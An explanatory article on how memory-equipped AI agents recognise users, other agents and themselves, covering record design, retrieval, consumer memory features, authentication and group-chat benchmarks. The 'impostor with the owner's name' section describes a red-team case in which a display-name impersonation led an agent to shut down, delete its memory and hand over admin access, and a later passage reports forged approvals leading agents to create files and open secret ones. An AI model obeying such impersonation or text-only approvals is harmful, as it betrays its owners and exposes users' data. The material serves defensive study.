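# How AI agents with memory recognise users, other agents and themselves across sessions

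## How an agent with a memory store meets someone again

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running other software. Many agents deal with the same people for months. For example, a support agent might return to a customer's complaint after a few days, or a coding agent to a repository it edited last week. To do this well, the agent has to recognise whom it is dealing with or whose work it is handling. The language model retains nothing from earlier conversations, so any recognition has to come from text that other software has saved and adds to the model's input.

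### Why every session starts blank

A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. Ordinary use doesn't change them, and they are the same for different users. The model's only other source of information is the prompt, the text that the surrounding software (the harness) assembles and sends with each request. The model doesn't remember previous turns even within a single chat, so the harness resends the whole transcript with the new message at the end. When the session (one continuous run of an agent) ends and the harness stops sending the transcript, the model retains nothing from it.

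Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, call models "stateless generators" because each call begins with a fresh context and the system has to reconstruct any continuity. The usual remedy is a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the model that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions. Each stored item is called a record. Zhou and colleagues explain the benefit using an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, that a shopping list replaces a recall problem with a recognition problem without enlarging the shopper's memory. Similarly, a model with a memory store has to use a few lines the store supplies rather than produce the history of a case from its weights.

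Unlike the shopper, who knows whose list it is, a model that receives a page of notes has no memory of writing them and has only the text to connect them with the person now typing.

The basic designs date from 2023. MemGPT treated the prompt like a computer's small working memory and swapped text between it and a larger outside store. MemoryBank stored events separately from user profiles and let little-used records fade. Generative Agents gave simulated characters in a shared environment a log of observations to search and reflect on. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, that Generative Agents had no control over who could read what.

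### One record, from the sentence to the prompt

In an invented example, Nadia, an office manager, types to her company's scheduling agent on a Monday: "Tom can't do Fridays before ten, he has the school run. That's for Grace, when she books the interviews."

During the chat or soon after it, the harness prompts a language model to pick out what is worth keeping, which might be the line "Tom is unavailable on Fridays before 10:00." The harness saves that line to the store with a date and an identifier, such as the user's account number. Three weeks later, Grace opens a session and asks the agent to fill the Friday interview slots. The harness turns her request into a query, ranks the stored records against it and pastes the best few into the prompt above her message. Choosing records this way is called retrieval. With the line about Tom in its prompt, the model suggests Tom only for slots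 from 10:00 onwards, and it looks to Grace as though the agent remembered.

Searching by identifier works only if the memory was stored under the right one. Nadia was typing, so a simple harness would store the line under her identifier, and a search limited to Grace's records would not find it.

A record can involve up to three parties. Here, Nadia is the author, who said it, Tom is the subject, whom it is about, and Grace is the owner, for whom the agent may use it. The difference is easy to miss in ordinary chat, because a person who tells an assistant "I'm vegetarian" is all three. The interlocutor, whoever is now talking to the agent, may be any of them or somebody else.

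Confusing a record's author, subject and owner is misattribution, and the damage depends on which two the agent confuses. If it takes the author for the subject, it stops offering Nadia early meetings on Fridays. If it takes the subject for the owner, it retrieves the record only when Tom is talking, so Grace books him for nine without seeing it. If it ignores ownership, a colleague with no part in the interviews who asks why Tom is missing from the morning list learns about his childcare.

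How much of this a record can express depends on its fields. Ding and colleagues model a stored item as having eight:

- the content itself
- the authority under which it may influence an action
- the scope within which the agent may use it (which users, tools, times and groups)
- the rules for changing it
- its provenance, meaning the sources and processing steps behind it
- a link to the decisions it influenced
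- its type, such as evidence, preference or commitment
- a timestamp

They find that most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. In this scheme, the author belongs under provenance and the owner under scope, but the subject has no field. It appears within the content as a name or, worse, a pronoun, and a name like "Tom" becomes ambiguous once the company hires a second Tom.

### Where recognition fails

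The extracting model has to work out that "he" is Tom and that the remark about Grace restricts who may use the record. If it drops that second sentence, the information about the owner is permanently lost, since every later step works from the record and not from the chat. Pasted text is harder. If a user pastes in a friend's email containing the words "I'm allergic to penicillin" and asks for a polite reply, a careless extraction may record the allergy as the user's. Ding and colleagues argue that records should be checked after they are written and before they influence anything, and that this check barely exists in practice. Of the 435 works they count, 269 deal with retrieval and 87 with validation of any kind, mostly as a side effect of filtering search results.

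An agent can save a correct fact under the wrong person. If Grace borrows Nadia's laptop, the agent saves what Grace tells it in Nadia's records. A cleanup step that merges duplicates may also combine the records of two people named Tom. Some builders give each user a separate store (a partition), which stops one user's sessions from reaching another's records but doesn't prevent the mistake with the borrowed laptop. Records can also go out of date, as when Tom's children change schools and the agent's memory still lists the old school as current.

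During retrieval, the search can miss the right record, and Zhou and colleagues observe that the system then behaves as if it had never stored it. The search can also return a record that belongs to somebody else. This counts as an exposure even if the model doesn't act on the record, because the wrong record has reached the prompt.

The last chance for error comes when the model reads the record. Suppose the store holds the note "prefers mornings", with no name attached, and the harness pastes it above a message from Grace. The model is likely to read it as a fact about Grace. If the note is about someone else, the model will have the wrong person, even if the record is accurate, properly filed and relevant to her request.

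These failures look alike from the outside. Grace sees only that the agent offered Tom at nine. Ding and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps and people. When an action goes wrong there, it is hard to tell whether the fault was in writing, organising or retrieving records, because the log of the run doesn't link the action to the records that led to it.

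### Kinds of store

The plainest store is a raw log of past conversations with a search function. A common choice for the search is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. For a query $Q$ and a stored text $D$ the score is

$$\sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(q)\cdot\frac{f(q,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(q,D)$ is the number of times the word $q$ occurs in $D$, $|D|$ is the length of $D$, and $L$ is the average length of the stored texts. $\mathrm{IDF}(q)$ is higher when fewer texts contain $q$, so "Tom" counts far more than "can". The constant $k_1$, typically between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$, typically 0.75, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long texts.

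BM25 is fast, easy to inspect and good at finding names, but it only matches words that appear in the text. If a message about Tom reads "he can't, he has the school run", it gets no score for the word "Tom". Many systems therefore add a search by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. That search can connect "childcare" with "school run", but it can just as easily return messages about other parents in the office. The log itself is very useful for recognition because a transcript normally shows which account sent each message.

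Extracted facts, like the line about Tom, are shorter and easier to correct. Zhou and colleagues cite Mem0 as a system with explicit operations for extracting, merging and forgetting them. But extraction loses the original wording and often the record of who said it.

Other designs connect records, either as linked notes or as a graph in which people and things are points and facts are the lines between them. Some graphs also record when each fact was true. An agent asked about interviews can follow the connections from Grace to the interview panel, then to Tom and his Fridays, even though no single record mentions all of them. Ding and colleagues warn that links can also join records meant for different people, so an agent following them can retrieve something the person asking had no right to see.

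A running summary needs no search. The harness keeps a page or so about the user, revises it from time to time and puts it into every prompt, so nothing on the page can be missed at retrieval. But the page takes up space in the prompt even when it is irrelevant, and summarising merges many statements by identifiable people into one with no identifiable source. This is probably the worst of the four designs for questions about who said what, yet consumer products have relied on it heavily.

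### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024 (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024). That version kept a list of saved items. In April 2025 the company added material drawn from all of a user's past chats. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes getting ChatGPT to print the result, a detailed profile that the harness inserted into every new chat. According to one entry, the user had not stated a preferred name, but "the name on their account is Simon Willison". The profile also led ChatGPT to add an unrequested sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where Willison lives, when he asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume.

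The system changed again in June 2026, when OpenAI started rolling out a version that curates memories in the background and gives users a summary to review, Thurrott reported. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists possible sources including past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to help, not before every reply. It can remember a name the user gives, and with chat history switched on it may also use the account name. Connected email complicates recognition, because a mailbox contains many statements by other people about other people, all reachable through one person's account.

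Anthropic has moved away from the running summary. The older version of Claude's memory kept a summary of the user's chats, updated it every 24 hours and added it to each new conversation outside a project.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics during a chat, and each project has its own memory. Users on paid plans can also have Claude search their old chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the topics as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. It also gives an everyday example of a record about someone other than its author. A user asks for an update addressed to a manager, and Claude already has on file who the manager is and how she likes updates written.

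Google's Gemini refers to past chats and generates "personalised insights" from them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the help pages published with it in October 2026. Users can view and edit a memory summary. Chats held while signed out are not connected to a user's Google Account. When personalisation differs between Gemini apps, Google advises users to check that they are signed in to the same personal account on each. An older help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, suggests telling Gemini things like "Remember that I don't own a car", which Gemini then takes to be about the account holder, even if someone else typed it.

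So all three products recognise a returning user by their sign-in. If a family shares one login, the products store everyone's preferences together as if they belonged to one person.

### Account, record, model or file

Research on personalised agents tends to assume that the agent already knows who the user is. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count user identifiers and records of past interactions among the things an agent has before a task begins. They write the agent's choice of action as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, the probability of an action $a_t$ given the state of the environment $s_t$, the agent's internal state $h_t$ and the preferences $p_u$ of user $u$. This formula describes how to serve $u$, with $u$'s identity taken as given.

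People who build and study these systems disagree about how an agent should know who it is dealing with. Some want the harness to check a verified account or credential before the model receives any input, so that the model doesn't have to guess. Others would label every record with who said it and whom it concerns, because a sign-in identifies only whoever opened the session. A third group would let the model infer identity from what people and agents write, which is sometimes the only evidence available, as with a forwarded message or an unsigned file.

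An agent also has to recognise itself across sessions. Its weights don't identify it, because thousands of other agents run on the same ones. Some developers therefore use an identity file, a stored description of the agent's name, character and history that the harness loads at the start of each session.

These approaches handle a borrowed laptop differently. Suppose a message arrives on Nadia's account: "This is Grace, what did I say about Tom?" A system that relies on accounts treats the question as Nadia's and searches her records. One that relies on labels can look for records with Grace as author, but it still needs evidence that Grace is asking. A model left to judge for itself might notice that the message sounds like Grace, but a competent impostor would also try to sound like her. An identity file helps establish who "you" refers to if the message adds, "and you promised to keep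 Friday free", but not whether the sender is Grace or Nadia.

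## The case for recognising people and agents by account or credential

In most software, typing "This is Grace" on Nadia's account doesn't open Grace's records; Grace has to sign in for that. People who apply the same rule to agents think the model should never decide who is talking. They would leave that to authentication, in which a system checks a claim of identity against something only the right person should have, such as a password or a registered phone. Each identity then gets its own partition of the agent's memory.

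The main argument is that text is poor evidence of who wrote it. Models may get better at spotting impostors as they improve, but impostors can use the same models to write their messages. A password check avoids this problem because writing fluently doesn't help an impostor pass it.

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, argues that a system has to decide who may see a record before it builds the prompt. Cutting the record from the reply afterwards doesn't undo the exposure. Testers can't reliably find the problem by reading replies, since a model may answer properly even with somebody else's record in its prompt.

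Sharing one memory among several users can cause harm even when nobody attacks the system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group's agent that learns one member's preferred settings for crystallography and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal unpublished work. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how information that is right for one user can spoil another user's results when the agent reuses it. Keeping a separate store for each user would prevent both problems, without anyone having to mark the settings as sensitive first.

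### From the sign-in to the right records

When Grace does sign in, a typical system finds her records like this:

1. The server checks her password and gives her browser an access token, a string that the server can verify later and that an outsider can't forge.
2. Her browser sends the token with every message. The harness verifies it and looks up the account it belongs to, say number 4182.
3. The harness ignores every other claim about who she is, including an account number elsewhere in the request or a name in the message.
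4. It searches the partition for account 4182 and pastes the best matches into the prompt.
5. If the agent saves anything from the session, the harness puts it in the same partition.

The model has no part in choosing the account, even when it searches memory by calling a tool, because the harness fills in the account number. If a message in Grace's session leads the model to look for Nadia's records, the search still covers Grace's.

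Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, write the rule for reading as

$$R(q,\pi,M_t)\subseteq\{m\in M_t:\pi\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\}$$

Here $M_t$ is everything in memory at time $t$, $q$ is the query, and $\pi$ is the verified person or agent making it. $R$ is the set of records the search returns, and $\mathrm{scope}(m)$ is the set of people and agents who may currently receive record $m$. For any query, the search may return only records whose scope includes $\pi$. If each user has a separate partition, the scope of each record contains only that user.

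Lin and colleagues pair this with a rule for writing, which requires every record to have an authenticated source with permission to write it. They note that the reading rule covers individual records. A summary made from several records needs its own check on everything that went into it.

### What happens when everyone's records share a pool

Builders haven't always kept each user's memory separate. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) demonstrated an attack that extracted stored records from an agent whose memory held all its users' histories. Isolating each user's memory would have limited the damage, but agent frameworks at the time had no standard way to do this.

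A pooled store ranks records by how well they match the query, regardless of who is asking. If Grace and a colleague both run interviews on Fridays, a search for "Friday interviews" matches both people's notes about equally well. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. In one test from *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), the top five notes included another customer's record in 86 of 115 retail tasks, though the agent accessed other customers' accounts no more often than it did without memory.

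Mudgal and colleagues studied this kind of disclosure in MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users. As Lin and colleagues describe the work, the leaks came from pooled retrieval that returned another user's entries, and each of these changes could block them:

- a separate partition for each user
- a filter on ownership labels during the search
- an ownership check on the records that the search returns

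A partition is probably the hardest of these to get wrong, because the search can't reach anyone else's records. An ownership filter keeps everything in one store, which makes sharing easier, but every route to the store has to apply it. A check on the returned records catches what a missing filter lets through, but it can leave the agent short of information. If four of the five best matches belong to other people, Grace gets one record, even when several more of hers rank lower. Liu's system avoids this for its summarised long-term memory by putting the permissions into the query, so the search fetches only permitted records.

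Memory systems sometimes lack the filters needed to keep users or agents separate. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users, and that a later issue report described a search function that left out the filter for agents. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a test for such gaps that uses 300 probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. A probe counts as a leak if the search returns even one unauthorised passage, whatever the model then writes.

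ChatGPT had a failure of this general kind before it had a memory feature. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took the service offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats in their own history. In a report four days later, the company blamed a bug in an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a data store. Requests from different users shared a pool of connections to Redis. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay on the connection and go to the next request that used it. Some users may also have seen the first message of someone else's new chat, and the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

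Everyone involved had signed in correctly. The system lost the link between the data and its owner several steps later, in a part of the software that few people would connect with recognising users. Recognition by account or credential therefore needs a good sign-in page, and every component between the sign-in and the prompt also has to keep the identity attached to the data.

### An impostor with the owner's name

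*Agents of Chaos*, a laboratory study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (February 2026), shows what can happen when an agent has to check an identity itself. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had persistent files, email accounts and access to the messaging service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging, memory and tools. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. A researcher called Chris owned an agent named Ash.

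Ash had already refused another researcher's requests for information about other users. That researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash had kept track of user IDs, which stay the same when a display name changes, so it noticed the mismatch and refused again.

The researcher next contacted Ash in a new private channel, still under the name Chris. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own earlier suspicions. It inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that the researcher was its owner, and checked nothing else. It then complied with requests to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and character, and reassign administrative access.

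The impostor used the same false name both times, but only the first channel's history contained an ID that Ash could check the impostor's against. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is available in every channel. They call this a partial fix. It works on Discord, but an agent may also deal with people through services that offer no stable ID it can verify.

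Under this remedy, the model still compares the IDs. A strict version of the authentication view would have the harness compare them and withhold the owner's privileges whenever they differ, however convincing the conversation. The episode shows that an agent can make the right check in one session and skip it in the next, but as a single case from an exploratory study, it does not indicate how often agents would fall for such an impostor.

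Agent frameworks don't reliably reject forged approvals on their own. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw with an outsider's message containing a made-up approval from a trusted reviewer. When the agent carrying out tasks relied on approvals written in text, all four frameworks accepted the claim and created an unauthorised file. All four rejected the forgery when a dedicated reviewer had to issue a structured authorisation record and a coordinator checked its fields before any action was taken.

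The frameworks accept identity claims made only in text unless the developer adds a check. They give agents and sessions identifiers, but Lazer and colleagues warn that these don't necessarily establish an authenticated identity.

The model's own judgement was uneven in the same study. Agents in all four frameworks ignored a message that claimed the developer's authority to get a secret file opened, but agents in three of the four opened it when a message presented the file as necessary for a complete summary. All the experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A current model might well resist more of these messages, but it would still be judging them by their text.

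### Credentials for other agents

Agents increasingly deal with other agents, which have no face or phone number to check. Programs usually identify each other with digital signatures. An agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. When the agent connects, the receiving system sends it a new random number. The agent signs the number with the private key, and the receiving system checks the signature with the public key. Someone who records the exchange can't reuse it later, because the next number will be different.

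Within one company, a list of public keys may be enough. Agents from different companies may have no shared list, and decentralised identifiers are meant to work without one. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for these identifiers in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. The identifier is an address created from a public key, and it leads to a document with the agent's public keys and the places where others can reach it. Whoever holds the private key controls the identifier, so no central registrar has to issue it. Ramil and colleagues think this suits agents better than email addresses do, because operators can quickly copy and retire agents across platforms that don't trust one another.

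Other parties can add verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. For example, an auditor might sign one about the model, or a person might sign one authorising the agent to spend up to a certain amount until Friday. The identifier can be used for memory in the same way as Grace's account number. Once the harness has verified the signature, it opens that agent's partition.

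A valid signature shows that the caller controls a key, but not which model or which copy of an agent is using it. Ramil and colleagues point out that an operator could register a valid identifier, build a good reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one, and the signatures would still be valid. Two copies of an agent with the same key would also look like one agent. Some proposals publish a hash of the model, a short fingerprint computed from its files, alongside the identifier. But the hash is only a declaration unless someone can check which model is running.

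Ramil and colleagues propose a framework with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of its behaviour over time, a decentralised identifier, and a signed link to a responsible human. They intend the behavioural profile to expose a swapped model even when the identifier and the declared fingerprint look correct. They prove several security properties under stated assumptions, but they leave out the special hardware that could verify what a machine is running. The framework therefore relies heavily on the behavioural profile, which is also its weakest part, because a substitute that behaved normally until there was something to gain could be hard to catch.

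An agent's model can change for legitimate reasons. An operator who upgrades an agent will probably want the agent's partners to keep recognising it and to keep what they have stored about it. The key can support that because it identifies whoever controls the agent, but a signature can't establish whether the upgraded agent is still the same agent.

### When one account is not one person

The case for recognising people by account is strongest when one person talks to an agent alone, through one account. A smart speaker in a family kitchen may have several users. Google distinguishes them with Voice Match, which recognises a person's voice and connects it to a Google Account. Google says up to six people in a home can use it. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, which also covers the newer Gemini for Home assistant, each account can have only one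 voice profile, so a couple who share an account can't both enrol with it.

A voice match is weaker evidence than a password, but it still fits the view because separate software identifies the speaker, so the language model doesn't have to infer who is talking. But Google warns that someone else who speaks to a shared device may be able to use a person's linked music and video services. Turning Voice Match off also stops personal results, but Google's *Turn off Voice Match for your home or device* explains that users can turn them back on without it. The device then can't distinguish the account holder from a guest.

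Group chats cause a different problem, because it can be unclear which memories the agent should use even when everyone is signed in. ChatGPT offered group chats for up to twenty people from November 2025. It could identify the account it was answering, since each reply counted towards that person's usage limit (OpenAI, *Group chats in ChatGPT*). But it neither used nor created personal memory in these chats (Tech Edition, 2025). If it had used one person's memory to answer them, everyone else in the chat would have seen the result.

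That rule protected people's privacy, but it also stopped the agent from using anything it knew about them. One user complained in a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT treated the creator of a group "like a stranger". The rule now matters only for existing group chats. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to start or join one since 9 July 2026, and existing ones are read-only in the UK.

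Liu proposes a less drastic rule. The trouble with labelling records by user, Liu argues, is that one user belongs to several audiences, and the label can't separate what she said in private from what she said in a group. Liu's system therefore gives each record an audience, meaning the people present when the agent recorded it, and admits record $F$ to conversation turn $C$ only if

$$V(C)\subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F)$$

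where $V(C)$ is the set of people who can see the current turn and $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$ is the record's audience. Everyone now present must have been in the original audience.

Suppose the scheduling agent belonged to Nadia alone, and she used it in a group with Grace and Tom. It could bring up something from the group when Nadia was talking only to Tom, but it would never repeat in the group what Tom told it in that smaller chat. Nadia could draw on everything when she was alone with the agent. If the software can't establish who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and uses only public records.

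Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, and no forbidden record entered a prompt. Liu acknowledges that this was expected, because the rule excludes such records by construction. The test mainly shows that the software followed the rule, including in the 16 cases where it had to fall back on public records. The guarantee also assumes that the messaging service identifies the participants correctly, which it fails to do when Grace is on Nadia's laptop. An audience also doesn't show which member of the group said what. That would require a speaker label on each statement.

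People who use several channels create the opposite problem. Grace may have separate accounts for company chat, email and her personal phone, and an agent that keeps a partition for each will treat her as three people. Liu identifies an audience by its members instead of its channel, so a record can follow a person from one channel to another. This works only if something has already established that the accounts belong to the same person. Matching them by display name would let the false Chris pass as the real one.

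One person with one account may still want to keep some memories separate. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's project-only memory stops chats in a project from drawing on conversations outside it, and stops chats outside from drawing on those in the project. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a system with separate memories for each user, each agent, and each pairing of a user with an agent. In one example, a user wants all agents to use the same filename and sections, but each to use a different sign-off date. After the first round, the memory shared by all the user's agents held the common format and one agent's date. The entries for two other agents held their own dates, with a warning that the rest used a different one.

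Strict separation can also keep a record from the person it was meant for, as with Nadia's remark about Tom's Fridays. Liu's rule would withhold that remark from Grace too, because Grace wasn't there when Nadia made it. Liu accepts some overblocking so that the software doesn't have to infer who should know what.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a system called ShareMem that relaxes the separation between users for one kind of record. Agents serving different users share experience of how to do a task, while each user's preferences stay in a store that the others can't open. An agent could then pass on how to book a meeting room without revealing who prefers which room. But the system also has to decide whether each record is about the task or about a user, and checking passwords doesn't help with that.

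## The case for recording who said what in every memory

Suppose Grace and Tom share a group chat with their company's scheduling agent, and each has signed in on their own device. Tom writes, "Nine is too early for me." Grace then writes the same words. If the agent stores only one record, "nine is too early", it can't book either of them properly. It needs two records, one about each person. When either of them later asks, "When can I start?", the agent should answer from that person's record.

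The sign-in verifies the sender of every message here, but the sender's name can disappear when a memory system extracts facts from the chat. Supporters of this view would attach an author and a subject to every record and keep both through every later rewrite. They would also have the agent take account of who is asking when it searches memory.

The best argument for recording who said what is that a message's meaning often depends on who sent it. "The interviews are moving to Thursday" is a decision if it comes from Grace, who runs the interviews, and perhaps only a rumour if it comes from Tom. A more capable model could make better use of the sender's name, but it couldn't restore a name that an earlier step had deleted.

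### Two habits from one-to-one chat

In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to two assumptions carried over to memory systems from chats between one user and one assistant.

The system uses a user ID only to choose whose records to search, then ignores it. That is enough when Grace is alone with the agent. In a group, everyone's messages are in the same store, so the ID can't narrow the search, but it still matters for interpreting each message. Yang and colleagues give the example of "token", which means a unit of text to people who work on language models and a login credential to people who design systems. An agent that knows the asker's job can tell which meaning is intended.

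The other assumption is that a new statement should overwrite an older one that conflicts with it. This is reasonable when one person changes her mind. But if Grace prefers morning interviews and Tom prefers afternoons, both preferences hold, and an agent that keeps only the later message loses one of the two preferences it needs to find a compromise. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) describes two related faults in memory systems. They store a remark about somebody under the speaker's name, and they let a group's decision replace the record of who disagreed.

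GroupMemBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, expresses the alternative as a formula. Each message $m_i$ has an author, a time and a text, and the agent updates its memory after each one, so that $\mathcal{M}_i=f_{\mathrm{update}}(\mathcal{M}_{i-1},m_i)$. When user $u_q$ asks question $q$ after $T$ messages, the answer is

$$a=f_{\mathrm{ans}}(q,u_q,\mathcal{M}_T)$$

In a one-to-one chat, the user asking the question, $u_q$, never changes, so designers usually leave it out. In a group, the right answer can change with $u_q$ even if the question and the memory stay the same. For example, an agent can't answer "When can I start?" without knowing who is asking, even if every stored message is correctly labelled with its speaker.

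### How memory systems do on GroupMemBench

The benchmark uses synthetic workplace chats. GPT-5 wrote 30,000 messages for each of four fields: technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. Each field has between 6 and 18 participants, each with a role, a level of expertise and a writing style. A program chose who would write next and whom they would answer, which produced threads and side discussions. About a quarter of the replies challenge something, and about 5% of messages contain a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong detail. The groups also sometimes reverse their decisions.

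There are six types of question:

- multi-hop questions, which require facts from several distant messages
- knowledge-update questions, about a decision that changed
- term-ambiguity questions, in which the asker's word for something differs from the word in the message with the answer (a manager's "alignment" might be an engineer's "PPO", the name of a training method)
- user-implicit questions, which contain "I" or "my" and depend on who is asking
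- temporal questions, about dates and order
- abstention questions, which the chat doesn't answer, so the agent should decline

A language model drafts each question from a message in the chat. A baseline agent then searches the chat and tries to answer it. If the agent succeeds, the question goes back to be made harder; otherwise, it enters the benchmark.

These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the eight systems tested, all with GPT-5 writing the answers. BM25 and embedding search work on the raw messages, and the other four process them first. Mem0 extracts short facts, A-Mem links notes together, HippoRAG builds a graph of the people and things mentioned, and Hindsight rewrites messages and later consolidates what it has written.

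| System | Multi-hop | Update | Ambiguity | Implicit | Temporal | Abstention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| Embedding search | 36.3 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| Mem0 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| A-Mem | 35.2 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG | 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
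| Hindsight | 42.3 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |

Hindsight has the best average, but its lead over BM25 is only about 20 questions out of some 700. Without the term-ambiguity questions, BM25 would be slightly ahead. BM25 also needs no model calls to build its index, while Hindsight's memory cost an average of $32 per field.

No system got more than 27.1% of the knowledge-update questions right, and Mem0 got only 4.67%. Yang and colleagues report that Mem0 added new statements and kept the obsolete ones instead of overwriting them. They attribute Hindsight's low score to consolidation that locks in old decisions. These results show that memory systems handle a group's changing decisions badly, but they don't directly show that overwriting is the cause.

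The scores also don't measure how often an agent would fail in a real office. The test includes only questions that the baseline failed, which excludes easy ones, so a system that scores 46% might answer most everyday questions correctly.

The selection can also affect the ranking. Yang and colleagues describe the baseline only as a competent retrieval agent. If it resembled BM25 or embedding search, the selection removed many of the questions that raw search handles well, and the table understates how well raw search performs. BM25 still answered 78% of the abstention questions correctly, so the baseline either worked differently or sometimes failed by chance. Selecting for failure can also let in questions with wrong reference answers, because a correct reply to one counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of the automatic judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 99, but they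 checked only whether replies matched the reference answers.

### When the label is right and the search ignores it

Yang and colleagues divided the wrong answers into retrieval failures, where the search never returned the message with the answer, and reasoning failures, where the search returned it but the model still answered wrongly. Depending on the system, retrieval failures accounted for 41–79% of questions and reasoning failures for 7–24%, so most errors arose in the search, before GPT-5 tried to answer. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) divides its test of group assistants similarly, with 1,374 questions on recovering a memory and 1,021 on using one.

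The exception was questions about ambiguous terms, where accuracy stayed below 40% for nearly every system even with the right message in the prompt. An author's name on a message doesn't show that "alignment" and "PPO" refer to the same piece of work. To make that connection, the agent would need some information about how each person or role talks.

One question from the finance chats shows how retrieval can fail even with good labels. User_13, a compliance officer, asked, "Who do I need aligned on formatting rules" for a plan to fix inconsistent reports. User_13 had already posted the answer, which was Finance and Data Engineering. But User_7, a data analyst, had written about the same problem several times.

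A-Mem's top three results were all posts correctly labelled with User_7's name, and User_13's message did not appear. None of the three posts mentioned whom User_13 needed, so A-Mem returned an empty answer. The search ranked posts by topic and did not use the labels. A search that matched "I" to User_13 and checked that user's messages first would probably have found the answer.

Embedding search nearly failed in the same way. It ranked User_7's posts first and second and User_13's message seventh out of ten, so a system that retrieved only five messages would have missed User_13's. BM25 ranked that message second. Hindsight had rewritten the message but kept User_13's name attached to the request, and GPT-5 answered correctly.

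Mem0 had reduced several people's messages to a line naming the topic, and GPT-5 guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". HippoRAG found similar requests from other people, and GPT-5 combined their lists into an answer that was too broad. These failures show that a memory has to keep each author's name with what they wrote, and that the search has to use that name. Yang and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common each failure is.

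### Better labels or less rewriting?

If BM25 nearly matches the best memory system, the simplest remedy might be to stop rewriting messages. That result is compatible with the case for labels, because the raw messages BM25 searched already carried each author's name and role. The case for labels depends on whether a system that does rewrite messages can avoid the losses by keeping better labels.

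Owolabi's experiments suggest that memory systems can lose track of who said what when they extract facts from messages. The SocialMemBench benchmark has 1,031 questions, scored from 0 to 1, about 43 synthetic groups of friends, relatives, neighbours and hobbyists, with 4 to 30 members each. Four systems that extract facts had average scores between 0.12 and 0.18, while embedding search over the raw messages averaged 0.346. On questions about who had expressed a view, the four systems scored between 0.25 and 0.46, and raw search scored 0.82.

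Owolabi then built Subject-Mem, which also extracts facts but stores each one under the person it describes. It scored 0.78 on the questions about who had expressed a view and 0.321 overall, close to raw search on both. Subject-Mem may differ from the four systems in other ways, but its results are good evidence that shortening messages does much less harm when the system keeps track of the people in them.

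Another possibility is that a weak model put every system that rewrites at a disadvantage, since both benchmarks used the small GPT-4o mini to write the memories. Owolabi tested this by using the larger GPT-4o to extract facts for Graphiti, one of the four systems, but Graphiti's overall score didn't improve.

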